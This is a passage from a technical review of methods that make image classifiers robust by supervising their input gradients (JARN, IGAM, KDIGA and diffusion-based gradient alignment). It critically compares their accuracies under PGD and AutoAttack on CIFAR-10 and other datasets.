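Croce and Hein retrained JARN on CIFAR-10 with the original code and got 93.79% clean accuracy, almost the same as Chan and colleagues' network. The retrained network's robust accuracy was 0.26% under AutoAttack, whereas the original paper reported 15.5%.

AutoAttack's more sophisticated components were hardly needed. Ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five random restarts, reduced accuracy to 1.89%. The same attack with steps of $2\epsilon$ reduced it only to 9.67%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only to 71.43%.

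Given this result, JARN is no longer evidence that image-like gradients make a classifier robust. JARN also suggests that a classifier can have such gradients and almost no robustness. Chan and colleagues showed that JARN's gradients resemble the images and cover more of each image than the gradients of an adversarially trained network, which are concentrated around the object.

JARN is a strong counterexample to the claim that a gradient resembling the input implies robustness, but a weaker one to the claim that gradients that can generate recognisable objects imply robustness. Chan and colleagues judged resemblance by eye from gradients at natural images, and didn't run the large targeted attack that Ganz and colleagues use to test for perceptually aligned gradients.

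Croce and Hein did not evaluate the combination of JARN and one-step adversarial training. The combined method's accuracy was still falling at 20 attack steps, so the 46.7% may be an overestimate too. The network also trained on adversarial images, so its robustness can't be attributed to aligned gradients alone.

### How gradient masking misleads an attack

One cause of gradient masking is an overconfident network. Writing $p_i$ for the softmax probability of class $i$, the loss gradient is

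$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \big(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\big).$$

If the network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, every $p_i$ in the sum is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network whose test accuracy appeared to be 78.94% under PGD but was only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

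For this reason, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)}{f_{\pi_1}(x) - f_{\pi_3}(x)},$$

where $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the numerator and the denominator equally. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither.

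A jagged loss surface can also mask gradients. The gradient is accurate at the image, but the slope changes a short distance away. One-step adversarial training is an extreme case. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a network trained this way scored 94.5% under a one-step attack, higher than its clean accuracy of 91.7%, but 0.01% under 20-step PGD. They explain that the attack stays trapped near the image in its early steps and escapes only after more steps.

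JARN's results fit a milder version of this explanation. Twenty steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss weren't enough, but PGD succeeded with more steps, so vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the main cause.

Chan and colleagues had checked for masking using transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on a substitute network and apply them to the target. If the target's own gradients are useless, perturbations from a substitute may work better. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network left JARN with 76.7% accuracy, far above the 15.5% from attacking JARN directly, and Chan and colleagues concluded that its robustness doesn't rely on masking. However, the comparison shows only that attacking JARN directly works better than using perturbations from another network, not that the direct attack had run for long enough. Perturbations computed on a second copy of JARN, trained from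 a different random start, left 17.4% accuracy, so the two copies had mostly the same weaknesses.

### IGAM: copying the gradients of a robust network

The same group also tried a different target for the gradients. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019), a student network learns to match the loss gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. The method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), keeps the discriminator from JARN but gives it a different task, which is to tell the student's gradients $J_s$ from the teacher's gradients $J_t$. A further term penalises the squared distance between the two gradients for the same image:

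$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_{adv} \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{diff} \, \|J_s - J_t\|_2^2.$$

The student trains only on natural images. The teacher may have been trained on a different dataset, in which case the method replaces its last layer with one trained on natural images from the student's dataset and keeps its other weights frozen. If the two datasets have different image sizes, the method crops, pads or resizes the images for the teacher and backpropagates through that operation to get a gradient of the right shape.

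On CIFAR-10, with the same threat model, Chan and colleagues used teachers from MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network with a new last layer | 33.4% | 0.44% | 0.12% | not given |
| Student of an MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | not given |
| Tiny-ImageNet network with a new last layer | 77.2% | 33.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
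| Student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The best-supported result is for the student whose teacher saw images enlarged by interpolation. Its accuracy hardly changed between 20 and 100 attack steps, and it ended within about two points of adversarial training. The MNIST teacher's student had 43.5% accuracy at 20 steps, but its accuracy was still falling quickly, from 56.9% at 10 steps. The student trained with the learned filter had similar clean accuracy and a similar decline, and fell to 18.7% after 100 steps, so the MNIST student's 43.5% may be a large overestimate of its robustness. It would also be strange for so much robustness to come from an MNIST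 network that had almost none on CIFAR-10.

Chan and colleagues tested IGAM only with one-step attacks and PGD. Because JARN failed under stronger attacks, even the flatter IGAM results need a check with AutoAttack before they can count as measurements of robustness. The two methods still differed greatly under similar attacks, with 100 steps of PGD leaving JARN with under 2% accuracy and the best IGAM student with 43.0%.

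Chan and colleagues tested the two matching terms separately on CIFAR-100, with a CIFAR-10 teacher. With only the squared-distance term, the student reached 3.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, with 78.4% clean accuracy, about the same as a standard network. With only the discriminator, it reached 16.0% under PGD, but clean accuracy fell to 58.9%. Both terms together gave 21.7% robust and 62.4% clean accuracy, close to adversarial training's 23.5% and 60.4%. At the strength tested, matching each image's gradient contributed little alone. Most of the gain in robustness and most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the discriminator.

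Chan and colleagues also compared the students' gradients by eye. Among students of the Tiny-ImageNet teacher, they saw the familiar correlation, with the more robust students having less noisy gradients. These students differed in how the method adjusted the images for the teacher and, in most cases, also in the weights on the two matching terms.

### KDIGA: matching outputs and gradients together

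Knowledge distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities, usually to get a smaller network with similar accuracy. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a gradient term to the usual distillation loss and called the result KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment):

$$\lambda_{CE} \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f^s(x), y) + \lambda_{KL} T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f^s(x)/T, f^t(x)/T\big) + \lambda_{IGA} \big\| \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f^s(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f^t(x), y) \big\|_2.$$

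Here $f^s$ is the student, $f^t$ is the teacher, KL measures how far apart their class probabilities are, and $T$ is a temperature that softens those probabilities. The method uses no discriminator and trains the student on clean images. The last term compares whole vectors, so it trains the student to match both the length and the direction of the teacher's gradient.

Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet test images, using small perturbations of at most 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6/255).

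| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 68.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (teacher) | 63.1% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-18 student of that teacher | 54.2% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| Standard vision transformer, ViT-S/16 (teacher) | 77.6% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 student of that teacher | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

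The student of the robust teacher is much more robust than a standard network, this time under AutoAttack. But the teacher's advantage grows with the size of the perturbation, and at 0.01 the student has only about an eighth of the teacher's robust accuracy. A larger student doesn't close the gap. Under PGD at the same perturbation size, a ResNet-50 student scored 12.4% and a ResNet-101 student scored 12.7%, while the teacher, also a ResNet-50, scored 49.0%.

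The transformer rows are more surprising. A student that matched the gradients of a standard, mostly vulnerable transformer was four times as robust as its teacher at 0.003, and not far behind the student of the robust teacher, so it can't simply have inherited its robustness. The gradient term may mainly smooth the student. A standard ResNet-18 has large, noisy gradients, and the term penalises them whenever they differ from the teacher's. If the teacher's gradients are smaller, the term works partly as a gradient-norm penalty. Shao and colleagues didn't include a network with only such a penalty, so their experiments can't separate its effect from that of matching the teacher's gradients. Their main example of a student beating its teacher uses a different transformer, but that transformer's clean accuracy is 77.7% in one set of results and 80.1% in another, which makes the comparison less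 reliable.

One CIFAR-10 experiment distilled an adversarially trained WideResNet into MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, MobileNetV2's accuracy was 0% with standard training, 5.97% with ordinary distillation and 17.81% with KDIGA, while the teacher's was 56.68%. KDIGA also had the highest clean accuracy of all the students, 93.03%. The same attack overestimated JARN's robustness, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

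Shao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with KDIGA is at least as robust as its teacher if the training loss is zero at every image and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. The first condition can't hold exactly, because the cross-entropy is zero only when the correct label has a probability of 1, which no finite logits can produce. As the student approaches that limit, its loss gradient also goes to zero, so matching the teacher's gradient constrains it less and less.

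Their second result needs neither assumption. For any perturbation within the threat model, the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's is at most the sum of the two networks' departures from linearity near the image, their losses on the clean image, and the size of the perturbation times the mismatch between their gradients. Gradient matching directly reduces only the last term. The departure from linearity is essentially the quantity $\omega(\epsilon)$ in Finlay and Oberman's condition.

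On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they compared KDIGA with Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's clean predictions on adversarial images. The mismatch with the teacher's gradients was almost the same for both students, 0.587 for KDIGA and 0.569 for ARD. But under PGD at 4/255, the KDIGA student scored 30.16% and the ARD student 49.49%. The KDIGA student's loss also departed from linearity about twice as much at that radius, 2.561 against 1.326. A student's robustness therefore depends on more than how closely it matches the teacher's gradient at the image. KDIGA still made the student much more linear than ordinary distillation did (5.960), although its training objective has no term for linearity.

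### Why a robust teacher makes the test circular

Ganz and colleagues' circularity objection is about robust training in general, but it applies directly to a student trained to match a robust teacher's gradients. The student never trains on adversarial images, but the gradients it matches depend on what the teacher learned from millions of them.

KDIGA could pass robustness from teacher to student without perceptual alignment playing any part. Suppose at some image, one wrong class $j$ receives nearly all of the probability that doesn't go to the correct label $y$. The loss gradient is then approximately $p_j(\nabla f_j - \nabla f_y)$, and the logit gap $f_y - f_j$ equals $\log(p_y/p_j)$. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities and loss gradient has the same gap and the same gradient difference, so it also has the same first-order distance to the decision boundary. This would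 be true even if the teacher's gradients looked like static to a person.

Transfer experiments don't show which property of the teacher's gradient benefits the student. The student may benefit from the gradient's visible structure, its short length relative to the logit gap, or its concentration on few pixels, which helps against L-infinity attacks. Adversarial training changes all of these at once. A better test would compare teachers that are equally robust but differ in how meaningful their gradients look, or would scramble the gradients' visible structure while preserving their length. Neither IGAM nor KDIGA includes such a comparison. The transformer teacher comes closest, since it shows that a student can gain some robustness from a teacher that isn't robust, but Shao and colleagues didn't examine whether its gradients looked aligned.

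Robustness can also pass between networks without gradient matching. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ARD, students could inherit a large amount of robustness from a teacher's outputs on clean images alone. Shao and colleagues say that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness, but their CIFAR-10 figures show that it preserved some. At 1/255, accuracy under PGD was 7.43% with standard training, 42.74% with ordinary distillation and 60.68% with KDIGA. Part of what looks like gradient transfer may therefore come from the output-matching term that KDIGA shares with ordinary distillation.

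Training a network to match a robust teacher's outputs and gradients at clean images gave real protection against small perturbations under AutoAttack on ImageNet, but very little at 2.6/255. This result and JARN's failure suggest that the content of the target gradients matters more than whether they resemble an image. Ganz and colleagues avoided robust teachers by taking their targets from class images and diffusion models.

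## Supervising gradients with class images and diffusion models

Ganz and colleagues choose in advance the direction each class gradient should have, then train an otherwise standard classifier so that its gradients match. They do this to avoid copying robustness from a teacher model. They train the classifier only on the training images, with ordinary random crops and flips.

### The alignment objective

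The method needs a target vector $g_i(x)$, with the same shape as the image, for every training image $x$ and every class $i$, including the correct one. With $C$ classes, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left( 1 - \frac{\nabla f_i(x) \cdot g_i(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)\| \, \|g_i(x)\|} \right).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second is the alignment loss, weighted by $\lambda$. A small constant keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

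At each training step, the program computes the logits and backpropagates from each one to the pixels, which gives $C$ class gradients. It then takes the cosine between each class gradient and its target. Because the class gradients are differentiable functions of the weights, the program can backpropagate through this whole calculation to find how the weights should change. On CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues save computation by using ten randomly chosen classes at each step.

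Each class contributes 0 to the sum if its gradient points the same way as the target, 1 if the two are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a ten-class network starts with a sum of about 10. The cross-entropy of a network that gives every class the same probability is 2.3. With $\lambda = 2$, the alignment loss therefore starts out almost nine times as large as the cross-entropy.

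Ganz and colleagues list that value in the published paper for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with targets from a diffusion model, and 0.4 or 0.5 for targets from class images. A later revision gives 1.5 and 0.2 instead but reports the same accuracies for these networks, so it is unclear which settings produced them.

JARN and KDIGA constrain only the loss gradient, whereas this objective supervises every class gradient separately.

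*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, an earlier workshop paper by Ganz, Kawar and Elad, also tried the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier as targets. They compare this to approximating the robust classifier by a Taylor series, where the cross-entropy roughly fits its outputs at the training images and the alignment loss fits its slopes there. Because taking targets from a robust classifier makes the test circular, they used the resulting networks only as an upper bound on what the objective could achieve.

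### Targets from class images

The simplest targets rest on the idea that the gradient for class $i$ should point from the current image towards images of that class. Ganz and colleagues choose a representative image $r_i$ for each class and set

$$g_i(x) = r_i - x.$$

They tried three ways of choosing the representative. The "one image" method uses one arbitrary training image per class, which is simple but ties the gradients to whatever that image shows. The "class mean" method averages all the training images in a class, which avoids depending on one image, but the average can be an uninformative blur if the poses and backgrounds vary too much.

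Ganz and colleagues note that multiplying the mean by a constant can make it about as long as an ordinary image. This scaling changes the target's direction as well as its length, because $r_i - x$ is close to $-x$ when $r_i$ is short.

The "nearest neighbour" method picks a different representative for each image $x$ by searching a small random sample of class $i$ for the image closest to $x$ in L2 pixel distance, excluding $x$ itself. Two images can be close by this measure because their backgrounds are similar, even if the objects look different. Ganz and colleagues suggested combining the last two methods by dividing each class into clusters and using the nearest cluster's mean, but they preferred to keep the method simple.

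If the representatives $r_i$ are fixed, a classifier with logits $f_i(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_i\|^2$ has zero alignment loss, because the gradient of each logit is $r_i - x$, which matches the target exactly. This classifier predicts the class with the nearest representative, so the boundary between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their representatives. Using the distance to the nearest of several images per class gives a nearest-neighbour classifier in the same way.

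Aligning a network with these targets therefore pulls it towards a simple classifier based on pixel distances. This could make the network smoother and more robust even if people saw nothing meaningful in its gradients. A pixel-distance classifier would do poorly on varied photographs, so the alignment loss conflicts somewhat with the cross-entropy.

### A test on a line

Ganz and colleagues first tested the nearest-neighbour targets on a two-dimensional dataset whose points all lie on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$. Each of the two classes has three clusters of 1,000 points. The clusters of one class are centred at $x_1 = -50$, $-10$ and $30$, and those of the other at $-30$, $10$ and $50$, so the classes alternate along the line. Within a cluster, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1.

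Ganz and colleagues trained two networks with the same random seed, each with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. One used only the cross-entropy loss, and the other also used the alignment loss. Both classified all 600 test points correctly. Under a ten-step PGD attack with an L2 limit of 15 and a step size of 2, the standard network's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the aligned network still classified 453 points (75.5%) correctly.

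Neighbouring cluster centres are 20 apart in $x_1$ and 40 apart in $x_2$, so they are $20\sqrt{5}$, or about 44.7, apart, and the midpoint is about 22.4 from each. An attacker who could only move along the line would need a perturbation of about 22.4 to move a typical point to the other class's side. The limit is 15, so nearly all successful attacks have to leave the line.

If the boundary crosses the line at the midpoint and is straight nearby, the cosine formula for linear classifiers puts it at a distance of $22.4\cos\theta$ from the cluster centre, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the line. This distance exceeds 15 when the cosine is above about 0.67, so the gradient only needs to be within about 48° of the line.

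Points closer to the boundary need better alignment. A point one standard deviation from the centre toward the boundary needs a cosine of 0.75. If all five boundaries crossed the line at the midpoints with the same tilt, a cosine of about 0.75 would give roughly the measured 75.5%, while perfect alignment would give about 99.9%. The real boundaries may not be equally tilted, but on this estimate the alignment loss removed only part of the tilt.

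Cross-entropy does little to remove a gradient component perpendicular to the line, as with other data on a subspace. But the nearest-neighbour target is the difference between two points on the line, so it lies along the line, and any perpendicular component of the class gradient increases the alignment loss.

Ten steps of PGD are a weak test, but Ganz and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries. The aligned network's boundaries were visibly further from the data, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that the objective can work by the mechanism in the cosine formula. It is much weaker evidence about images, because the dataset was built so that aligned gradients are the same as gradients along the data manifold.

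The vector $r_i - x$ can point off the image manifold even when $x$ and $r_i$ are both real photographs. For example, the midpoint between a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck is a double exposure of the two, which isn't a natural image. Ganz and colleagues' pictures of these targets show this effect as a faint second image over the first.

### Targets from a diffusion model

Ganz and colleagues take their fourth set of targets, which they call score-based gradients, from a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and teach a network to recover the clean image from the noisy copy $x_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise.

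A good denoiser also gives an estimate of the score. If $x_t$ is the clean image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, then

$$\nabla \log p(x_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t] - x_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t]$ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability. A denoiser that also receives a class label $y$ gives the class-conditional score, $\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y)$.

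A classifier needs the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$ instead. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(y \mid x_t) = \log p(x_t \mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x_t).$$

The frequency of the class, $p(y)$, doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. The target is therefore the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score:

$$g_y = \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t).$$

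Substituting the denoising formula for both scores cancels $x_t$ and leaves

$$g_y = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t, y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t]}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The target is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image given the class, minus its estimate without the class. In the conference slides, Ganz and colleagues show these targets for a picture of a frog. The target for "car" adds wheels, the target for "dog" turns the frog into a dog's head, and the target for "frog" strengthens the frog's own features. The changes are concentrated on the object and preserve the structure of the image.

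The subtraction requires two scores with matching scales and errors. Ganz and colleagues get both from a single diffusion model with $C + 1$ labels, where the extra label means "no class". During training, they draw this label with probability $1/C$ and pair it with images taken evenly from all the classes, so the model's output for it estimates the unconditional score. With one model, they don't have to rescale the outputs of two networks before subtracting them.

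Choosing the noise level involves a trade-off. With very little noise, $x_t$ reveals the clean image $x$ almost exactly, so the denoiser's predictions with and without the label differ by a tiny, visually meaningless amount. With a great deal of noise, $x_t$ contains almost no information about $x$, and the target approaches the class mean minus the mean of all images, whatever the input image. Ganz and colleagues illustrate this with targets at $t = 100$, $2000$ and $4000$, and use a single medium level.

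Their diffusion model follows an existing code release. Its documentation, as mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, uses 4,000 steps and a cosine noise schedule for CIFAR-10. If they kept these settings, $t = 2000$ is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an L2 norm of about 28, compared with 0.5 for the usual L2 attack.

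### What stands in for the clean-image gradient

The classifier takes clean images, but its target gradients are computed from noisy ones. Ganz and colleagues connect the two by assuming that $\log p(y \mid x) \approx \log p(y \mid x_t)$ at the chosen noise level. This assumption is doubtful when the noise is strong, because a clear photograph of a frog may become hard to tell from one of a deer. Even if the two log-probabilities were close, their gradients might not be, since functions with similar values can have very different slopes.

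The better argument for these targets is that they visibly add features of the chosen class to the image, which is what Ganz and colleagues want from a perceptually aligned gradient. The derivation doesn't show that a perfect classifier of clean images would have the same gradients.

The noise also complicates the test of the causal claim. The score-based target is the gradient of the best possible classifier of noisy images. Kaur and colleagues' smoothed classifier, whose base network was trained on noisy images, was both robust and perceptually aligned. The student classifier is never trained on noisy images, but its targets come from a model that was trained on millions of them. This is a much weaker concern than using an adversarially trained teacher, because no stage involves an attack, but some of the student's robustness could still come from the smoothness that noise gives the targets.

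There is also a mismatch between the target and the quantity being trained. The target is the gradient of a log-probability, while the alignment loss acts on the gradient of a logit. The slides treat a classifier's input gradient as $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, but the two are related by

$$\nabla \log p_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) - \sum_j p_j(x) \nabla f_j(x),$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. The sum is the average of the class gradients, weighted by probability, and it is the same vector for every class.

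This matters most when the classifier is confident. If $p_y$ is close to 1, the average is almost equal to $\nabla f_y$, so the log-probability gradient for a wrong class is approximately $\nabla f_i - \nabla f_y$. The distance to the decision boundary depends on this difference, which the alignment loss controls only indirectly. Using logits still has a practical advantage, because the log-probability gradient for the correct class is close to zero when the classifier is confident and has no stable direction to align.

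Score-based targets do limit one shortcut, which is to reduce the alignment loss by adding the same function to every logit. Exact score-based targets, weighted by the class probabilities, add up to zero:

$$\sum_i p(i \mid x_t) \, g_i = \sum_i \nabla p(i \mid x_t) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Therefore, no single vector can have a positive cosine with all of them, so a common shift can't satisfy every target. It could still help with most of them, especially when one class is much more probable than the rest.

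### Training cost

Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues found that their objective was 2.13 times faster than adversarial training with seven PGD steps and 6.14 times faster than with 20 steps.

They measured these speeds with a batch size of 1, which probably favours the alignment objective. For ten classes, each update takes one forward pass, ten backward passes to the pixels and at least as much work again to backpropagate through those gradients. That is more than 20 passes, compared with 16 for seven-step adversarial training and 42 for the 20-step version. A GPU processing one image can compute the ten class gradients in parallel, but it has to run PGD steps one after another. Ganz and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers with a batch size of 64, which leaves the GPU less spare capacity, so the advantage over seven-step training could shrink or disappear.

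The speed comparison also leaves out the diffusion model, which takes several hours to train on CIFAR-10. The model must then produce a target for each of the ten classes for all 50,000 training images. With one unconditional score per image shared across the classes, this takes about 550,000 network evaluations. CIFAR-100 has as many images but a hundred classes, so it takes about five million.

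Ganz and colleagues compute the targets once per dataset, before training the classifier, and can reuse them for several classifiers. They also point out that training the diffusion model only at the noise level they use would take much less compute. Class-image targets don't need a diffusion model, but they gave less robust classifiers than score-based targets on every dataset where Ganz and colleagues compared the two.

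## How robust the gradient-supervised classifiers were

Ganz and colleagues used their large targeted attack to confirm that each classifier's gradients had become perceptually aligned. They then measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the test that JARN had failed, in both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

### CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18

The main experiment uses the standard CIFAR-10 threat models of L2 perturbations up to 0.5 and L-infinity perturbations up to 8/255. For comparison, Ganz and colleagues trained two networks of the same size with seven-step adversarial training, one for each norm.

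| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned with class means | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with nearest neighbours | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned with score-based targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
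| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

The standard network has no robustness. With the alignment loss, the same architecture correctly classifies 42% to 55% of test images under L2 attacks, although it never trained on an adversarial or noisy image. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since one of AutoAttack's components uses no gradients. The score-based network's accuracy also falls under larger attacks, as it should, to 30.43% at an L2 size of 1.0 and 1.92% at an L-infinity size of 16/255.

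Ganz and colleagues call the score-based result comparable to adversarial training, which is fair for L2 attacks. Of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, the score-based network still gets 70.5% right under attack and the L2-trained network gets 70.1%, so the 5.4-point gap in their accuracy under attack comes from a difference in clean accuracy. But the network trained against L-infinity attacks beats the score-based network in every column of the table. At these perturbation sizes, the score-based network beats an adversarially trained network on an attack the latter wasn't trained on in only one case. Under the L-infinity attack, it scores 23.97% and the L2-trained network scores 19.63%.

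All the aligned networks are much less robust to L-infinity attacks than to L2 attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect the cause is the cosine similarity in the alignment loss, which is a Euclidean measure. The formula for the distance to the boundary supports this, because L-infinity attacks are most effective when the gradient spreads over many pixels, and the alignment loss doesn't directly penalise spreading. Targets made from class images cover the whole picture, while score-based targets concentrate on the object. That could explain why the score-based network did about twice as well as the others against L-infinity attacks, though Ganz and colleagues did not measure how concentrated the gradients were.

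Their baselines also look weak. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench whose entry mentions no synthetic images has 52.48% robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, about 15 points more than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 here, and is more accurate on clean images. In the L2 norm, the best ResNet-18 reached 67.68% in late 2020, against 60.82% here. The comparison is a little harsh, because those leaderboard entries use refinements that plain adversarial training lacks. But Ganz and colleagues trained their baselines with the same learning rate and number of epochs as their own method, and adversarial training often needs different settings. The score-based network has less than half the L-infinity robust accuracy of the leaderboard ResNet-18, and about 12 points less in L2.

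### Larger perturbations and other attacks

Adversarial training protects best against the attack it trains on. Since the alignment loss involves no attack, Ganz and colleagues expected it to generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. They tested this with larger perturbations and with seven further attacks from the Foolbox software library. The table compares the score-based network with the network adversarially trained on perturbations of L2 size 0.5.

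| Attack | Adversarial training, L2 | Score-based targets |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L2 size 1.0 | 18.81% | 30.43% |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity size 16/255 | 0.50% | 1.92% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 29.86% | 42.59% |
| Contrast reduction | 20.02% | 44.71% |
| Gaussian blur | 28.03% | 51.54% |
| Blended uniform noise | 34.95% | 34.30% |
| FMN, which changes as few values as possible (L0) | 43.03% | 40.96% |
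| FMN, which minimises the summed change (L1) | 31.60% | 40.24% |
| EAD, which combines L1 and L2 | 8.57% | 33.64% |

The score-based network wins seven of these nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. The network trained against L-infinity attacks compares better with it, scoring lower at an L2 size of 1.0 (25.26%) but about four times as high at 16/255 (8.02%).

An obvious missing comparison is adversarial training at an L2 size of 1.0, which, as Ganz and colleagues acknowledge, would give more protection at that size and lower clean accuracy. The score-based network's clean accuracy is already 8 points below that of the L2-trained network. It may therefore behave much like a network adversarially trained for a larger radius, in which case its advantage here would reflect the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness and have little to do with how well it generalises. The Foolbox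 results are also hard to interpret because Ganz and colleagues don't state the size of the perturbations.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention layers instead of convolutions. It usually needs more training data than a convolutional network. Ganz and colleagues trained a small ViT with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked it under the same threat models as the ResNet-18.

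| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Aligned with class images (three variants) | 78.06–79.00% | 13.73–15.47% | 0.15–0.21% |
| Aligned with score-based targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

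Here the score-based network beats both adversarially trained networks by 18 points against L2 attacks, and it is more accurate on clean images than the standard network. Adversarial training did badly, as it did in earlier work on transformers that Ganz and colleagues cite. The comparison shows that the alignment loss is easier to use on a small transformer than their version of adversarial training.

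The three networks aligned with class images are harder to reconcile with the paper's thesis. Ganz and colleagues report that these networks' gradients also looked more aligned than the standard network's, yet their L-infinity robustness is practically zero and their L2 robustness is about a quarter of the score-based network's. Part of the gap between them and the score-based network may come from the weight on the alignment loss, $\lambda$, which in the revised version of the paper is 3 for the score-based transformer and 0.1 for the others.

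### Other datasets and architectures

Ganz and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-100, STL and Tiny ImageNet. STL has ten classes and larger images than CIFAR-10 (96 by 96 pixels), but only 5,000 training images. For CIFAR-100 they used the CIFAR-10 threat models, and for STL they reduced the L-infinity perturbation size to 4/255. They do not give the perturbation sizes for Tiny ImageNet.

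| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | Standard | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| STL | Aligned with class means | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| STL | Aligned with score-based targets | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| STL | Adversarial training, L-infinity | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |
| STL | Adversarial training, L2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
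| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Aligned with class means | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Aligned with score-based targets | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, L-infinity | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, L2 | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 61.19% | 2.37% | 0.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Aligned with class means | 50.04% | 19.21% | 3.14% |
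| Tiny ImageNet | Aligned with score-based targets | 57.40% | 25.21% | 5.50% |

The score-based network's lead over adversarial training looks most impressive on STL, at almost 20 points in both clean accuracy and L2 robustness, but most of the robustness lead comes from the baseline's low clean accuracy. The L-infinity adversarially trained network retains 84.4% of its clean accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 88.2% for the score-based network. If the adversarially trained network had matched the score-based network's clean accuracy and still retained 84.4% of it, its L2 robustness would have been about 63%, and the lead would have shrunk from 19.6 points to about 3.

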